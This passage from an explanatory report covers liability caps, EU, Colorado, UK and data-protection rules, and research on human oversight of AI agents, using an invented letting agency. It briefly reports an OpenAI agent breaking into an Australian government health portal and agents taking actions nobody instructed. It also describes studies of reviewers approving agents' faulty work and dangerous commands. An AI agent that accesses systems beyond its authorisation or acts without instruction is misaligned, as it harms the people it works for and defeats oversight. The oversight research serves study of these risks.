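The suppliers' best argument for capping their liability is that their prices are too low to cover large losses. In the invented case, the model provider earns €6,000 a year from the integrator's account. If the agent had a 2% chance each year of sending €400,000 to the wrong person, the expected loss would be €8,000 a year, more than the account brings in. Without a cap, the model provider would have to stop customers from using the model for payments or raise its prices sharply, even for customers who only draft letters and don't create this risk.

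Suppliers also argue that they can't foresee every use. A model provider can't easily tell whether a customer paying €500 a month runs a recipe website or handles other people's rent. The letting agency knows how much money it holds and can limit what the AI agent may spend. A single faulty update could also affect thousands of customers on the same day, which makes the provider's total exposure hard to predict.

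But a cap only shifts the loss above it from the supplier to the customer. A loss of €370,000 could bankrupt a firm of 20 people, while a large provider could spread it over all its customers. A cap also weakens the supplier's incentive to take care, because preventing a €400,000 mistake saves it no more in liability than preventing a €6,000 one. The supplier also has a reputation to protect, but a small customer's loss seldom makes the news.

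The argument about unforeseeable uses is weaker for agents that suppliers sell to handle money. OpenAI tells customers to give its agents "appropriate purchase guidance" and to raise errors promptly with their bank, so it expects the agents to spend money and sometimes make mistakes. The argument is weaker still for the integrator, which connected the agent to the bank account and knew what the agent was for, so the integrator should accept a higher cap than the model provider. However, the integrator is also the company least able to pay, so a higher cap would be worth little unless it had insurance to match.

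### When a court can reject a cap

A supplier can't always rely on its cap, but businesses get less protection than consumers, and the rules differ between countries.

In England, under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't limit its liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. It can limit liability for other losses from negligence only if the limit is reasonable. The same test applies to a breach of contract if the customer accepted the supplier's standard terms. The supplier has to prove that the limit was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the limit is a sum of money, the court considers what the supplier could afford and whether it could have insured itself.

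In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of people in a council's area, so the council set its local tax too low. The council claimed about £1.3 million, but the supplier said the contract capped its liability at £100,000. The courts rejected the cap because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance and the council had been in a weak position to bargain. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits on liability against a claim of about £5.5 million, because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract on equal terms.

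An English letting agency that accepted its integrator's standard terms would be in a position closer to the council's. But a two-person integrator has far less money than the supplier in that case, and a low cap is easier to justify when the supplier can't afford to pay more, so the agency might well lose. Its best argument would be that the integrator could have bought insurance cheaply.

**Ireland.** The invented Dublin agency has fewer grounds for challenging the cap, because Irish law has no general requirement that contract terms be reasonable when one business sells services to another. The Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 requires suppliers to use due skill and care, but a clear contract term can change or remove this duty if the customer is a business. The agency would have to argue that the cap, properly read, doesn't cover what happened.

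Anthropic and OpenAI both choose Irish law for their contracts with customers in the UK and the EU. The English reasonableness test generally doesn't apply to a contract under foreign law unless the supplier chose that law mainly to avoid the test. A letting agency in Leeds could therefore challenge its local integrator's liability cap as unreasonable, but probably not Anthropic's.

**Germany.** German courts review standard terms between businesses much more strictly. A supplier can't use them to limit its liability for gross negligence. If it breaks one of the contract's essential duties, even through ordinary carelessness, any cap on its liability must cover the typical, foreseeable loss. If the cap is too low, the court ignores it rather than raising it to a fair amount, and the supplier is liable for the whole loss. A €30,000 cap for an agent that sends out €400,000 at a time would probably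 fail, unless the two firms had genuinely negotiated it.

Anthropic and OpenAI choose Californian law for their contracts with customers outside Europe. That law doesn't let a company limit its liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's Supreme Court confirmed that this rule covers caps on liability as well as complete exclusions. The rule would rarely help an organisation after an agent's mistake, because suppliers hardly ever intend such mistakes.

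Gross negligence is a more realistic ground for recovering more than the cap. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, but Anthropic's terms make no such exception. In a 2011 case about computer-training licences, the Irish High Court described gross negligence as missing the required standard of care "by a significant margin", and the Supreme Court upheld its decision the next year. An integrator that built a check on bank details but tested it badly was probably just careless. One that agreed to build the check, never did, and switched on the payments anyway might have been grossly negligent. Proving this would help the agency only if its own contract made an exception for gross negligence, or if the law required one.

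Some laws restrict the terms of particular kinds of contract. The EU's Data Act protects businesses from unfair terms that another business has imposed on them, including limits on liability for gross negligence, but it covers only obligations concerning data. It might help a firm whose supplier wiped its records, but is unlikely to help one whose agent paid a fraudster. Colorado bans certain indemnities in AI contracts.

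In November 2023, Australia extended its unfair-terms law to cover more small businesses and introduced penalties. That month Google made changes to its cloud terms that no small customer could have negotiated alone. To comply with the law, it changed five clauses, including those on billing and payment disputes, and added a section for Australian customers, according to Google Cloud's log of changes.

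Even a successful challenge to a liability cap may recover little from a small supplier. If a court rejected the hypothetical integrator's cap but the firm could pay only €50,000, the agency would still bear €350,000. Unfair-terms law is most useful against suppliers that can pay, but the agency often has no contract with them.

### What a small buyer can change

A firm of 20 people has almost no chance of changing a model provider's terms. Larger customers sometimes can, and OpenAI gives a signed order form priority over its standard agreement. But even the US government's version of that agreement, which has different wording on how OpenAI may use customers' data, makes the customer "solely responsible" for its use of outputs. Anthropic can change its terms 30 days after posting an update, so a small firm should at least make sure somebody receives the notices.

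The integrator is easier to negotiate with, because a two-person business may need the customer as much as the customer needs it. Raising the overall cap is the obvious request, but the integrator may refuse or charge more for it. The letting agency could ask instead for:

- a higher cap only for payments to the wrong account, matched by the integrator's insurance
- no cap for gross negligence
- access to the agent's log, and notice before the integrator changes the model
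- no test versions of software for anything that moves money
- a written list of the checks the agent must make before it pays anyone

The list of checks may be worth the most, though it costs the integrator very little. "The agent will not pay a new account until a named member of staff has rung the client" is much more precise than a promise of reasonable skill. The bookkeeper could test it in ten minutes by sending a message with made-up bank details. If the check later failed, the agency could show, without hiring an expert, that the integrator had broken its contract.

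The agency can also reduce the amount at stake without anyone's agreement. Suppose its bank limited the agent to sending €25,000 a day, and the bookkeeper checked the payments each evening. She would probably catch a fraud after one day, so the loss would be within the integrator's €30,000 cap. The agent would then need 16 days to send the largest client's rent, so it would make more sense for staff to make the few very large payments themselves.

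## What regulation requires of an organisation that uses an agent

A contract can settle who pays for an AI agent's mistake, but it can't release either party from its regulatory duties. These duties come from both new AI laws and older laws on consumer protection and personal data. The new laws are more detailed but apply to fewer uses, so the hypothetical letting agency's repairs agent falls mainly under the older ones.

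### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides most duties between deployers and providers. Under the definitions reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the letting agency were in Dublin, it would normally be the deployer of its agent, and the integrator would be the provider.

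The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties as the provider of a "general-purpose AI model". The Act covers companies that supply the EU market even if they are based elsewhere, such as in California, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The agency would be a provider if it ordered a custom-made agent and ran it under its own brand, much as it might become a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. Being the provider of a repairs agent adds little work. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The agency could ask the integrator to start every message with a line saying that it comes from an AI, and anyone in the office could check that the line was there.

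### Which uses are high-risk

The most demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. The others have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, and a small organisation is more likely to use one of these.

| Use by a small organisation | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering tenants, booking repairs, paying contractors | No | Not on the list |
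| Filtering job applications or ranking candidates | Yes | Recruitment is listed |
| Assigning work to staff according to their past behaviour | Yes | Managing workers is listed |
| Scoring whether a person is likely to repay a loan | Yes | Creditworthiness is listed |
| Scoring whether a tenant can afford the rent | Possibly | Depends on whether this counts as creditworthiness |
| Choosing between tenants on other grounds | Probably not | Housing has no entry of its own |
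| Marking students' exams at a language school | Usually | Evaluating learning is listed |
| Flagging payments that look fraudulent | No | Not on the list |

Annex III lists systems by what they are for, which is a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do. A repairs agent that misjudges a gas leak could kill someone, but the annex doesn't mention domestic repairs, and answering messages about a boiler doesn't make the agent a component of the boiler.

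A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only files job applications by date. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as one that ranks candidates by their work history. The provider must document why the exemption applies and register the system, so a customer can ask to see the documentation and the registration.

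### What a deployer of a high-risk system has to do

Suppose the Dublin agency buys a tool that ranks job applicants. Article 26 of the Act sets out a deployer's duties, which will apply to new systems of this kind from December 2027.

| Duty | Could the agency perform it without technical staff? |
|---|---|
| Use the tool according to its instructions | Yes, if they are clear, as the Act requires |
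| Assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" | Partly: a manager knows about hiring but would need training on the tool |
| Make sure that any data it controls is relevant and representative enough | Mostly: it can supply an accurate job description and complete applications |
| Monitor the tool, and suspend it and report if it appears to present a risk | It would notice absurd results but could miss subtle ones |
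| Report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities | Yes, once it recognises one |
| Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | Yes, if it can export and store them |
| Tell affected staff and applicants about the tool | Yes |

The Act doesn't require the person overseeing a system to be a software specialist, but they need to understand what the tool is for, recognise when its ranking looks wrong and have the power to overrule it. Someone who meets these requirements may still miss errors.

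Monitoring is harder, because some faults only become visible across many cases. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of younger applicants and 20% of equally good older ones. If the agency receives 30 applications from each group, the tool would shortlist about nine younger and six older people, and a gap of three could easily be due to chance. The tool's provider might see 3,000 applications from each group across all its customers, and chance would not plausibly explain a gap of 900 to 600. The agency can therefore follow its monitoring instructions perfectly and still not discover the discrimination.

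The duty to keep logs has a different weakness, because it covers only logs under the deployer's control. An agency whose supplier holds all the logs has none to keep. The provider must keep the logs it controls, but Article 26 doesn't give the agency a general right to read them, so the agency would need to negotiate access in the contract.

Firms that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness must also consider in advance how it could affect those people's fundamental rights, such as the right not to be discriminated against. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire to simplify this. A small lender could describe whom it lends to and how those people can complain, but it would depend on its supplier to explain how the AI's credit score might disadvantage some of them.

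Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for most breaches as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure is the limit. A firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most

3% × €2,000,000 = €60,000

for such a breach.

### How a customer can become the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, integrator or other company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

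- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment firm might do this by selling a supplier's ranking tool under its own brand, although the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. A freelancer might do this by replacing the part of a hiring tool that scores candidates.
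- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the agency advertises for a property manager and receives 60 applications. A colleague forwards them to the repairs agent and asks for the best five. The agent can read documents and answer questions, so it produces a list. It is now doing recruitment, although nobody has changed its code. A regulator might treat a single request as misuse by one employee. If the agency did this for every vacancy, it would find it much harder to deny that it had changed the agent's purpose.

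The agency would then need a risk management system, technical documentation, evidence of accuracy and a formal assessment that the agent met the Act's requirements. A firm of 20 people with no technical staff could not produce these alone.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets out the help that the original provider owes in this situation. The provider must supply adequate technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers have an obvious reason to put that prohibition in their terms, which could leave the agency with all the duties of a provider and no right to the information it needs to perform them.

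An integrator that deliberately builds a high-risk system is better placed, because the Act requires it and the suppliers of the system's components, including the AI model, to agree in writing what information and technical access it will receive. The agency's best protection is a rule that staff may not use the repairs agent to judge job applicants or colleagues. The rule costs nothing, but someone has to explain it to the staff.

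### The July 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The European Union postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems already in use by the relevant date stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, though special rules apply to public authorities. According to the law firm Cooley, the exemption applies by type and model, so later copies of an unchanged product can also qualify. A hiring tool that the agency starts using in November 2027 might therefore be exempt from Article 26 for years. But suppliers often replace the AI models inside their products, and a big enough replacement could end the exemption without the agency noticing.

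The amendments also softened the AI literacy duty, which applies to every deployer, whatever the risk. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Law firms describe the replacement differently. Cooley writes that under the new duty, the Commission and member states "support and facilitate" firms' efforts, but that the substance remains. Lewis Silkin (2026) writes that providers and deployers must still act but need not achieve a particular result.

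Lewis Silkin's reading matches the text. Providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them, but they need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy. Government support is in addition to this duty.

The letting agency could comply by asking the integrator to spend an hour showing staff what the agent does, which mistakes it makes and how to switch it off. The fractional head of technology should attend too if they help to run the agent. A list of who came and what they learned would be useful evidence.

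### Colorado's act on automated decisions

Colorado's list includes housing, unlike the EU's. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about residential leases and purchases, jobs, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It excludes routine scheduling and customer service. If the invented letting agency were in Denver, the act would not apply when its agent booked plumbers, but it would apply if the agent ranked applicants for a flat.

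The act calls the company that supplies such a system its developer. This would usually be the integrator. A model provider does not become a developer merely because someone built its model into the system without the provider's knowledge.

Developers must give deployers information in a form they can reasonably understand, which matters to a firm without technical staff. The information must cover the system's intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, the kinds of data used in training (as far as the developer knows them), and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers must also notify deployers of important updates within a reasonable time. They can withhold trade secrets, but they must say so if the deployer needs the withheld information for its own notices.

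**Notices.** The Denver agency must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the technology. A prominent notice beside the application form is enough. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. It must also explain how the applicant can get more information, correct wrong data and ask for a review. On request, the agency must name the system, its version and its developer, as far as the developer has supplied those details. Staff could prepare all of this from templates. They would also need to keep records for three years.

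**Human review.** A rejected applicant can ask for "meaningful human review" of the decision. The act sets five conditions for the reviewer, who must:

- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's answer
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors

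Suppose the agent rejects a nurse because it has mistaken her weekly pay for her monthly pay. A property manager could spot the error by checking her payslip and offer her the flat without knowing how the model works. The review is harder if the agent has given her a low score for "reliability", because the manager needs to know what went into the score, and perhaps only the developer can explain that. The agency must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act doesn't define how much a firm of 20 people must spend.

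The 2024 law that this act replaces exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from several duties. The enacted text of the new act contains no exemption based on size, although commentators disagree about whether small businesses still have one.

#### Who pays for discrimination

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act's duties on documents, notices and reviews, so individuals can't sue under the act over a missing notice. If a breach can be fixed, the attorney general normally has to give the firm 60 days to fix it before suing. This period helps a small firm that has misunderstood a form, but it doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations.

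People can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. A court then divides fault between the developer and the deployer. If it awarded an applicant $50,000 and put 70% of the fault on the integrator, the integrator's share would be $35,000 and the agency's $15,000. Whether the applicant can collect the whole amount from one of them depends on existing law.

The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. If the agency used its repairs agent to choose tenants without telling the integrator, the agency would probably bear the whole loss. This condition resembles the EU's rule on changing a system's purpose, and a single casual request from staff could breach both.

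The act also voids indemnities that would let the integrator or the agency pass on the cost of its own discrimination. It makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documents and whose customer used the system for something it was not meant to do. The act doesn't change other commercial terms, so an ordinary liability cap might still be valid, and it allows both firms to claim on their insurance.

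#### Will it start on time?

The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had challenged in court. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the lawsuit might also delay the new act.

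A small firm in Colorado should plan for the state's new law to take effect on 1 January, the deadline that *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave on 20 November. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended, but the lawsuit it covers concerns the earlier law. California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January, but they cover only businesses that meet certain thresholds, so many small firms fall outside them.

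The attorney general's draft rules of October also kept the January date. The accompanying letter promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement. The objection is fair, although a small firm that posts its notices and answers requests for review is unlikely to be targeted first.

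State AI laws could also face a federal challenge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement on them in summer 2026. The FTC (2026) argued that federal rules override laws like "Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act" where the two conflict, because such laws appear to make companies alter what their models produce. It is unclear whether the FTC meant the 2024 law or its replacement. The argument looks weaker against the replacement, which mainly requires notices, records and reviews.

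### Consumer regulators treat the agent as the firm's own

The letting agency's ordinary work with tenants falls outside Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk rules, but consumer law covers much of it. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces that law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

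RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The consumer law behind it is binding, and under that law the CMA can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A British firm with a turnover of £2 million could therefore be fined up to £300,000, rather than £200,000. The CMA may also make it compensate customers.

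The guidance asks businesses to take four main steps:

- **Tell customers about the AI** if knowing might affect their decisions. The agency can do this without help.
- **Train and test the agent before using it.** Where a supplier does the work, the customer has to check that it was done. A property manager could run the same test with old messages as for leaks, this time comparing the agent's answers with tenants' actual rights.
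- **Monitor it regularly**, with a person checking its decisions. The CMA wants "someone with appropriate experience" to review conversations about refunds and customer service. A property manager who knows the law on deposits and repairs seems a better choice for this than a programmer who doesn't.
- **Fix problems quickly**, for example by changing the agent's instructions. This is where the agency depends on its integrator. If the agent starts telling tenants on a Friday that they must pay for their own boiler repairs, the agency may have to switch it off until Monday.

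Most of this work requires knowledge of customers and their rights, which a small business already has. The difficulty is finding the time, because the agent saves little work if the property manager reads every message. The guidance sets no minimum number of messages to review, so the agency could read every message about money and a sample of the rest.

More guidance may follow. The law firm TLT reports that the CMA and the regulators for data protection, communications and financial services asked for views on AI agents at the end of 2025.

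American regulators have taken a similar position, though less formally. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, someone asked FTC chair Andrew Ferguson about an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government health portal. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) quotes him as rejecting the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own". He called them tools and said "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

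These were spoken remarks, not a rule, and the comparison with a hammer leaves out the hardest part of the problem. A hammer doesn't choose what to hit, but the letting agency's agent paid the plumber twice without being told to. Ferguson's principle supports holding people responsible for the duplicate payment, but it doesn't settle how to divide that responsibility between the agency and the integrator.

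His record suggests that the FTC may sometimes pursue the user before the developer. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought it wrong to penalise a developer for what others might do with a multipurpose tool. The FTC later cancelled the order. However, it has since opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, so its position doesn't exempt developers.

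Ferguson also said that audit trails show what really happened. Zweifel-Keegan concludes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that companies will in practice need tamper-proof logs showing who authorised a task, what the agent had permission to do and which limits applied. This is a columnist's inference, and no FTC rule requires every business to keep such logs. But a firm that has them could at least answer an investigator's first questions.

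Consumer law may not cover everything an agent does. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits under existing law to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that US law covers agents that act without instructions. The law professor Paul Ohm gave a Senate subcommittee one reason for this doubt, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The main federal law against hacking applies only if a person intentionally accesses a computer, and there may be no such person if an agent breaks in on its own initiative.

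### Who answers for personal data

An agent that reads a letting agency's inbox handles names, addresses, bank details and sometimes information about tenants' health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies alongside the amended AI Act, and the UK has its own version of the GDPR. Both versions divide responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which uses the data on the controller's behalf.

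The letting agency is a controller because it decided to use tenants' data to arrange repairs. It doesn't need to understand the software to be one, since a controller can leave many technical choices to its processor. The integrator is a processor if it handles the data only to run the agent for the agency. A model provider that receives tenants' messages through the integrator is usually a further processor. If either company used the messages for its own purposes, such as developing another product, it would become a controller for that use.

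A controller may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" that they will protect the data. The agency can ask where the data goes, who can read it and how long each company keeps it, but may need its fractional head of technology to judge the answers. The agency also needs a contract that requires the integrator to follow the agency's documented instructions and get permission before bringing in other processors.

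That contract must require the integrator to allow audits and to give the agency the information it needs to show that the integrator is meeting these duties. This gives a small firm a stronger basis for asking about the agent's log than the AI Act does, at least where the log contains tenants' data. A two-person integrator will probably answer the request by email, while a large model provider is more likely to send a standard report that nobody at the agency can interpret.

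Suppose the agent asks a plumber to fix a tap and attaches the tenant's whole file, including her passport and bank statements. The agency must tell the data-protection regulator within 72 hours of learning of the mistake, unless it is unlikely to put the tenant at risk. If the integrator notices first, it must tell the agency without undue delay. An ordinary manager could fill in the regulator's form if the integrator could say which files the agent had sent. If nobody checks, the 72 hours may not start for weeks, but a firm with no means of noticing such mistakes may already have broken its duty to keep data secure.

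The tenant can claim compensation from the agency for financial loss and distress if the agency broke the rules, which is easier than suing for negligence. The integrator is liable to her only if it broke a processor's duties or ignored the agency's lawful instructions. If both are responsible for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. The agency could do little by itself to limit access to the file, but it could have told the integrator in writing that the agent must never open the folder of identity documents.

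Data-protection law also covers some decisions that the AI Act does not. If an agent rejected a prospective tenant with no human involvement, that would probably count as a significant automated decision under the EU's rules. The EU allows such decisions only in limited circumstances, and the person usually has the right to have a human intervene. The UK relaxed its version of the rules in 2025 but kept the right to challenge the decision and ask for human intervention.

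A firm can't always avoid these rules by having an employee sign off on each decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA could therefore be responsible for a decision even though a bank had formally refused the loan. A letting agency that always follows its supplier's score would put the supplier in a similar position, but the agency would still have to explain to a rejected tenant how it had used her data.

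## Human review by people who cannot judge the system

Many rules on automated decisions, including Colorado's conditions for human review, rely on a person who can overrule the AI system. A small organisation can easily appoint someone, but that person may not be able to recognise a bad decision. In recent experiments, people supervising AI agents missed most of the errors that weren't obvious, and were often sure they had missed nothing. They did better when they could compare the result with something they already knew.

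### What an approver needs

Suppose that after the duplicate payment to the plumber, the director of the invented letting agency requires the office manager to approve every payment before it is made. The AI agent sends him this request: "Pay £960 to heating firm for new pump, Flat 12. Invoice matched to job." He clicks "approve". The firm had sent a quotation, which the agent mistook for an invoice. A week later the firm goes out of business without fitting the pump, and the property owner loses the £960.

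To stop this payment, the office manager had to see what the agent was about to do, understand it, and compare it with independent evidence. He also needed enough time and the authority to refuse. All of this is harder for someone who doesn't know how the agent works.

He saw only the agent's summary, not the document behind it. People with more technical experience can make the same mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log when it showed three items added to a shopping basket, although the basket contained only two.

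He also thought "matched" meant that someone had confirmed the repair, but the agent had only compared the address and the price with an earlier message. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what an approver has to do: judge each decision as an expert in the task would, follow a plan with many steps, remember what the agent has already done, and anticipate side effects. It argues that the screens people use to supervise agents aren't designed to support this much mental work.

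If he had doubts, he might have asked the agent whether the pump was in place, without realising that it would probably repeat its mistake. A call to the tenant would have given him independent evidence. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own, an effect known as anchoring.

The agent asks him to approve about 30 payments a day. Opening the document, finding the repair record and ringing the tenant takes about six minutes, so checking everything properly would take

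30 × 6 = 180 minutes

or three hours a day. He has 20 minutes, which is 40 seconds per payment. Someone who knew where the agent tends to go wrong could spend those minutes on the riskiest payments, but he skims them all.

The reviewer's screen has a "reject" button. In his first week he used it on two payments that turned out to be correct, and the director asked him to stop holding up contractors. He had no technical argument in reply, only a feeling that something looked odd.

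Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw up a similar list of conditions from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can observe its actions, and have real control over it. Companies often provide a pause button or an approval screen without meeting these conditions.

### What researchers have found since 2022

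In 2022 the scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms in government. He concluded that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected of them. He also thought the policies could do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe and by shifting blame from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight worked before they relied on it.

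Much of the research available to Green concerned software that makes one prediction at a time, such as a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers have since tested people who supervise agents.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a fault that made an automatic check fail in another third, and had a hidden fault that the check did not catch in the rest. Participants readily noticed the visible faults but fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden ones, although they knew that the check covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the hidden fault, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

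Hardly anyone simply accepted the code. The table shows how far the participants got with the 71 hidden faults.

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults by reading and editing the code directly. They most often failed by checking the wrong thing. In one task, the program kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

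Participants with more programming expertise fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though these rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, so staff who use agents every day aren't necessarily better reviewers. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, so a director can't judge the quality of a review by asking how confident the reviewer is.

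*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested tasks closer to office work. Its 248 participants, recruited online, used an agent in a simulation to pay a credit card bill, book a television repair and do four other everyday tasks. The agent's plan for the repair was flawed, and only 3% to 10% of participants judged it correctly, depending on how much control they had. When the plans were sound, at least 75% judged them correctly. Most participants apparently trusted the agent's plans whether or not they were sound.

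Letting people edit the agent's plans sometimes made the results worse. When the agent set alarms by itself, it got them right 95% of the time, but only 75% when participants could edit its plan first. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was already old, and no real money was at stake. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily be better at finding those that remained. Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people stop expecting errors.

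Better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge an agent's answers, half of which were wrong. A new display listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with it and 73% with the old display, a difference too small to mean much. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one. A small firm choosing between two agents could easily prefer the one with the clearer display and end up more confident in its judgments but no more accurate.

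All these experiments used artificial tasks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, observe that most experiments on human oversight do the same, and that researchers have only begun to study oversight in real workplaces. People might check more carefully when their own firm's money is at stake. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks felt too unimportant for much effort. But workers also get tired and busy in ways that an hour in a laboratory doesn't reproduce.

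### Approving by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it acts. In everyday use, they approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

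An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why the checker was replacing permission requests as the default, so it had an interest in the human reviewers doing badly. The testers also had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often a bookkeeper would approve a fraudulent payment. The decline over a session is more relevant to the hypothetical office manager, who answers nearly the same question 30 times a day.

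People seem to pay more attention to decisions that are larger and less frequent. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval as a whole. Some of these rejections must come from users who have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the figure overstates how often users find errors.

A visible failure may make reviewers more careful, but not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that the office manager's extra care after the £960 mistake might not last through a few days of correct payments.

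Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop.

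Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for programmers, who make up much of Claude Code's user base. But the most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which the letting agency's office manager usually couldn't do. He also goes home at half past five, while the AI agent keeps working. If he turned off approvals as the experienced users did, he would give up checking each step without gaining effective monitoring in its place.

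### Where a lay reviewer does well

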